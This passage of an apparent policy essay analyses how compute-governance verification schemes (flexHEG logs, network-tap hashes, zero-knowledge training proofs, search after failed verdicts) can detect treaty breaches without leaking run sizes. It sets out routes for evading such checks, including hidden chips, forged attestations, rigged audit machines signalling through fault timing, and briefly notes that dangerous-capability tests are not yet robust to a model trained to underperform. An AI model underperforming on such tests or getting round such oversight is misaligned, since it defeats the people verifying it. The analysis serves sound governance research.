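The argument so far concerns totals that change whenever a run starts, lawful or not. The servers could instead count violations, with each chip sending a 0 if its work complies with the agreement and a 1 if it doesn't. A lawful run of 16,000 chips would then add nothing to the total, just as 16,000 idle chips would, and an unlawful one would add 16,000. This total satisfies the no-leak condition without any noise, and the verifier can still detect a breach. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the scheme isn't designed to hide unlawful runs.

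A modest amount of noise can hide hardware faults without hiding a breach, because the faults involve far fewer chips. At the error rate assumed earlier, about ten healthy chips would fail by mistake on an average day, and a prover might not want its rival to track its hardware faults. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 141 chips would hide any group of up to 100 faulty chips in a single total at *ε* = 1. A breach by 16,000 chips would be over a hundred times larger than the noise. The 1,070 chips that could reach the EU threshold in nine months would stand out after a day of hourly totals.

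Chips that don't report remain a problem. If the servers treat a missing report as a 1, every restart looks like a breach. If they leave it out, the number of reports drops and reveals the restart. They could instead keep the numbers of reports and failures secret and tell the verifier only whether enough chips had reported and whether few enough had failed. Prio is designed for sums and doesn't make such comparisons, but more general methods of computing on secret pieces do. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh thought these methods far too demanding in 2017 for processing millions of reports, but here the servers would need only a couple of comparisons an hour. The verifier would then have to choose a tolerance, as with a threshold signature.

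The larger difficulty is deciding which chips should send a 1. If the rule caps each run at 10^26 operations, no chip can apply it alone, because an H100 in the invented run performs only about 3 × 10^21 useful operations in 90 days. The chips would have to combine their counts to determine whether the run exceeded the cap.

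## One verdict for a whole cluster or site

The chips in a training run can combine their operation counts and send the verifier a single verdict, without revealing the total or sending a report from each chip. In the flexHEG proposal of Petrie and colleagues, the verdict could be a signed statement that the run took fewer than X operations. The verifier may still be able to work out the size of the run, mainly from the wording of the verdict and from the questions that follow a failed check.

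### How flexHEG counts a run's operations

In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, every chip starts a run with a cleared memory, a new session identifier and a count of zero. The counts then spread through the run along with the data:

1. Each guarantee processor opens a log with one entry, which pairs its session identifier with its chip's count so far.
2. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor puts a copy of its whole log in front of the data.
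3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any identifiers that are new to it. If both logs contain the same identifier, it keeps the higher count.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would pass on 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. If A then does another 500 operations and sends B the result, B replaces A's 2,000 with 2,500. Counts never fall, so the higher of two counts for the same session is the more recent.

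Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would take about 30 MB for a million sources, which they consider small beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. For the invented run of 16,000 chips, the log would take about 450 KB.

Restarts could make the log much longer. A run that resumes from a checkpoint has to keep its old log, or its earlier operations would not be counted. If each restart also gave every chip a new session identifier, the run would collect about 12.5 million entries (350 MB) over its roughly 780 restarts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of chips where necessary, and a similar summary of finished sessions would keep the log manageable.

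The count has a small built-in error because a chip that streams data over a long period may send the log and then do further operations that affect the end of the stream. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeded the allowance. The errors don't accumulate, because the receiving chip keeps the highest count for each source instead of adding that source's counts together.

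Data from outside the cluster is a more serious problem. A developer could train a model up to the cap, export it, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would log a hash of any incoming data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could then confirm that people had produced the data, perhaps by checking random parts of it. Or the scheme could accept only data whose hash is at least three months old. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, a developer would then need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

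Both remedies also leak information. An auditor who inspects training data learns far more than the number of chips. Even one who only records the date of a hash learns that somebody may be planning a run in three months, unless the developer registers hashes regularly whether or not it plans to train.

### Certificates and limits

The certificate that accompanies data leaving the run reveals the number of chips because it contains the detailed log. Encrypting the certificate wouldn't hide the number unless the sender also padded it to a standard size, since anyone could divide its length by 28 bytes to get the number.

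A guarantee processor can state that the total is below X without disclosing its log. Each processor adds up its own entries, compares the sum with X and signs the result. The logs nearly match after each gradient exchange, so a single signature can cover the run. The signature should be anonymous, because an observer who recognised the chip's key could find the site.

This statement is less useful to an auditor. Suppose a developer exports two models, each with a statement that it took less than 10^26 operations, and merges them. If both came from the same run, their combined total might still be below 10^26. If they came from separate runs, it could be nearly twice that. The auditor can't tell which is true without the logs, so a guarantee processor would have to read both logs and sign a new statement about the merged model.

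The parties also have to fix X in advance. A verifier who could choose a new X for each question could ask whether the total was below half the cap, then below a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Seven answers would give the total to within 1% of the cap. The verifier therefore shouldn't be able to change the rule alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors accept an update only if enough of the parties have signed it, and that a smaller majority be enough to change a number within an agreed range. A prover would probably insist on a veto over changes to X.

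Even fixed limits can reveal a run's size if there are two of them. Suppose an agreement requires extra safety tests above 10^25 operations and again above 10^26, and a daily verdict shows which limits a run has passed. At the assumed quadrillion operations a second per chip, the invented run passes the lower limit after about 7 days and the upper one after 72. The verifier can divide the 9 × 10^25 operations between the limits by the 65 days between the crossings to get a speed of 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day, which is the speed of 16,000 such chips. Counting back at that speed from the day the run passed the lower limit gives its start date. If there is only one limit and the run stays below it, the verdict never changes.

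### Run, site or country

A verdict can cover one run, every chip at a site, or every enrolled chip in a country.

| Scope | What a change reveals | What the verifier can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | When the run starts and ends, from the first and last verdicts | Whether this run kept to the rule | Everything the prover's other chips did |
| Site | Which building has a problem, after a fail | Whether every enrolled chip there kept to the rule | Which chips failed, and chips elsewhere |
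| Country | Only that something failed somewhere | Whether every enrolled chip kept to the rule | Where to send inspectors, and chips nobody enrolled |

Of the three verdicts, only the one on a single run reveals anything while everyone obeys the rules, because it exists only if the run does. A daily pass for a site or a country looks the same whether or not a run is under way, so it can meet the no-leak condition. The guarantee processors also have time to reach a daily verdict. If Monday's verdict goes out on Tuesday evening, a chip that was silent for ten minutes on Monday can still contribute. Only chips that stay silent too long to contribute count against the tolerance.

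In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest overlapping claims about chips, pods (groups of up to several hundred chips that work closely together) and whole data centres. A prover who cheats then has to keep several accounts consistent. Claims about smaller units also show an observer more precisely where a failure happened, so a privacy-minded prover would want the overlapping checks to run inside the site and only the site's verdict to leave.

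Harack and colleagues also describe a way to make a run's verdict binding. The hardware locks the finished model with one key from the prover and another from the verifier, and the verifier hands over its key only when the checks are complete. This gives the prover a strong incentive to cooperate, because the model is valuable. But the verifier also learns that a run has just finished. The prover could obscure the timing by submitting locked files on fixed dates, including dummies of the same size.

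Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden others. A verdict for a whole site can help with the known data centres, but even a national verdict can't help with hidden ones, because it covers only the chips that the prover has enrolled.

### Evidence that stays in the building

Another design leaves the chips as they are and records the traffic between groups of them. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the cables and compute hashes of it. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover loads the corresponding data into a sealed group of machines inside its own facility. Those machines check that the data matches the hashes, test whether it complies with the rules, and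 send out the result in an agreed format.

Harack and colleagues describe a similar stream of hashes, which would let the prover demonstrate compliance when and where it chooses. Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler version, like an aeroplane's black box, in which the prover stores its logs locally and nobody looks at them unless there is an incident.

The verifier can check a small random sample of records because a cheat has to escape every check. If 4% of the records contain evidence of a breach, 75 random checks will find at least one with 95% probability. If only 1% do, the verifier needs about 300 checks for the same probability. These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet, as long as each check reliably detects any evidence of a breach in the record.

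The hashes hide the data's contents, but their number and timing can reveal activity. If a tap produces one hash for every gigabyte, the verifier can count the hashes to measure traffic. A large run would show up as a sustained rise and each restart as a sudden drop. A tap can avoid this by sending one hash every minute that covers whatever passed through in that minute.

Little or no data passes through the tap in an idle minute, so the verifier could guess the contents, compute the hash and see whether it matches. The tap can prevent this by mixing a secret number into every hash. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) uses a keyed hash to stop a verifier who knows the likely traffic patterns from testing guesses against the published values.

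The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also shows how much a scheme can reveal without exposing the model. The chips compute hashes of six sets of intermediate results per layer at every training step, and the trainer publishes them in a chain. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that it carried them out correctly. If the trainer publishes each link as soon as it is ready, anyone can see every step and every pause between steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the length of training and the sizes of the proofs as public information, and accept that outsiders could infer the number of layers and the approximate scale. They argue that regulators already require developers to disclose both.

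Each of these proofs also carries a public running count of the operations so far. An observer can calculate the run's speed by subtracting one count from a later one and dividing by the time between them. The trainer could presumably keep the count secret and prove only that it is below the limit, since the rule concerns only the limit. It could also publish a single hash at a fixed hour each day, including days when nothing ran, but a dishonest trainer would then have until that hour to alter the day's record.

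The audits could also leak information. Repeating a training step takes longer than checking an idle minute, so the sealed machines should always return their results after the same delay. Faults are harder to disguise. One of the machines would belong to the verifier and would see the prover's data. If someone had rigged it to fail whenever a sample came from a training run, each failure would send one bit (the answer to a yes-or-no question) to the verifier outside.

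The two sides can agree on a maximum rate of faults and investigate anything above it. But the time of a fault can carry more than one bit. With hourly audits, a fault could occur at any of 720 times in a month. Even under a limit of one fault a month, the rigged machine, if it had access to the size of the run, could produce a fault at one of 100 particular hours to indicate that size to the nearest thousand chips. To limit the message to one bit, the verifier can be told only at the end of the month whether there was a fault.

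A chip can silently produce a wrong result, which makes cheating harder to police. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling such errors apart from cheating among their thirteen open problems.

### The search after a failed verdict

Suppose one chip causes the daily verdict for the invented fleet of 100,000 chips to fail. The verdict doesn't show which chip is at fault, but the verifier could find it by asking for a verdict on half the chips, then on half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on until one chip is left. This takes at most 17 questions, because 2^17 is 131,072. Laboratories save work in a similar way by testing pooled blood samples.

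A failure involving a training run would rarely affect just one chip. If a classifier mistakes the lawful 16,000-chip run for a forbidden one, all 16,000 chips are likely to fail together. Suppose the chips are numbered by their position in the fleet and the run occupies one continuous block. The verifier can find the lowest-numbered failing chip with 17 yes-or-no questions and the highest with another 17. It then knows the run's size and exact location.

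Scattering the run over the fleet would make the search much longer. If the run filled 222 randomly chosen racks out of 1,389, the verifier would need at least 875 yes-or-no answers to identify them all. Developers prefer to keep a run's chips close together, though, so the verifier can use the fleet's layout to shorten the search.

The order in which chips are numbered can also reveal where they are. To ask about half the fleet, the verifier needs a list of chips, and a list ordered by rack, hall and site shows how the prover's data centres are laid out. If the prover numbered the chips randomly instead, the search would reveal nothing about location, but the verifier could still use it to estimate the size of the run. With 16,000 chips failing, a random group of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one of them, while a random group of four would contain none about half the time.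 From 100 random groups of four, the verifier could estimate the number of failing chips to within about 13%.

Harack and colleagues raise the general problem for data on the layout of a country's electricity grid. A verifier could frame its questions so that the answers reveal more than the parties intended. The prover could also learn from the questions what the verifier already suspects. Random errors in the answers wouldn't solve this, for the same reason that noise in the totals didn't.

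An agreement could limit the search in several ways:

- **A limit on questions.** Three answers would narrow a single fault to 12,500 chips. With five sites, three are also enough to find the right one, and inspectors could take over from there.
- **Groups fixed in advance.** The verifier could ask about whole sites but not about halls, racks or groups of its own choosing.
- **A frozen record.** Each guarantee processor would sign what it knew at the moment of failure, and all later answers would refer to that record. The prover couldn't repair or swap chips during the search, and the verifier couldn't use the search to follow current work.
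- **A search inside the facility.** The prover can find its own failing chips. Machines that both sides have checked could confirm the cause and tell the verifier only whether it was a hardware fault, a classifier's mistake or a breach.

The search inside the facility protects a run best, but it depends on machines that both sides accept. Without such machines, the simplest substitute is a limit on questions, but either side can abuse it. If the limit is per year, a prover could cause a few trivial failures early in the year to use up the questions, then cheat. If the limit is per failure, a verifier with a rigged device could cause failures to get more questions.

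A developer can sometimes show that a classifier is wrong without submitting to a search. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could produce a small, harmless program that triggers the same false alarm, without revealing the real workload. This might settle most disputes about an imperfect classifier, though a cheating developer could also look for a harmless program that resembles a forbidden one.

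The agreement also has to specify how to treat missing answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a missing answer about a sampled step as a rejection and don't let the auditor pick another sample, since otherwise a cheating prover could lose exactly the records that would expose it. Baker and colleagues point out that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. But Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips often need maintenance or fail, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. It seems reasonable to excuse chips that don't report, up to the tolerance, and to treat a prover's refusal to answer an agreed question as a breach.

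### Untrusted hardware, hidden chips and complicated rules

A single verdict requires more trust in the hardware than separate reports do. A prover would have to invent 100,000 plausible histories to fake separate reports convincingly, but might need only one signature to fake a fleet-wide pass. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of processors that attest the code running inside them. Outsiders can't inspect how manufacturers design and make the chips, and anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could sign valid reports for a chip that doesn't exist.

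One possible answer, from Gloria Z, is to use open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Some are already in commercial products, but their manufacture is still hard to inspect. Another, from Harack and colleagues, is to have two independently designed systems, neither trusted by both sides, compute the same hashes, with only the prover's system keeping a copy of the data. A forged result would show up as a mismatch. The second looks like the most practical arrangement for two rival states, because each has to trust only its own equipment.

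Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose replacing most of the trust in hardware with mathematical proofs. They expect a working prototype in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips, and estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Nobody has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradients, for a model with even a million parameters, and the team concedes that it would have to redesign the protocol if it cannot produce one. The design also leaves out training across several data centres and two methods that leading developers now rely on, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning.

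It is harder to answer the objection that the verdict may not cover all the computing. Gloria Z describes a server that attests one approved program while its control software starts a second, unreported one. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If it secretly diverts 1% of that capacity, it takes about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The invented fleet, with ten times as many chips, would need about 12 days.

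A guarantee processor that handles all the data entering and leaving a chip would catch a second program on that chip, but not work on a chip that nobody enrolled. Harack and colleagues say the central challenge for such controls is showing that no secret parallel system exists. They suggest inspecting buildings, monitoring the entrances, and adding sensors for power, heat and sound. The power readings could reveal information about a run, so the sealed machines would have to compare them with the declared work and report only whether the two match. Finding data centres that the verifier doesn't know about would still depend on intelligence work and whistleblowers.

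The method also works best for simple rules. Checking an operation cap takes only addition and a comparison, and each chip can hold the whole log. For rules about how a developer trains a model, the guarantee processors may need a record of every calculation. Petrie and Aarne estimate this at about 10 kilobytes a second per chip. A job on 100,000 chips would therefore produce a gigabyte a second. That is too much for each device to keep a full copy, so the chips would have to divide the record and the checking among themselves.

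Some rules require judgement, and for these Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model inside the facility to review the logs. They also suggest rerunning newer versions on old logs, so that a cheat would have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues would also like to verify test results for dangerous capabilities, but they say nobody yet knows how to make such tests robust against a model trained to underperform. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not address the danger that prompted it.

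Rules that require judgement also weaken secrecy, because they are likely to produce more mistaken failures. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a different lawful run each month, and the agreement allows 34 questions after each failure. If each run occupies a continuous block of chips, the verifier could use the questions to learn the size and location of twelve lawful runs a year.
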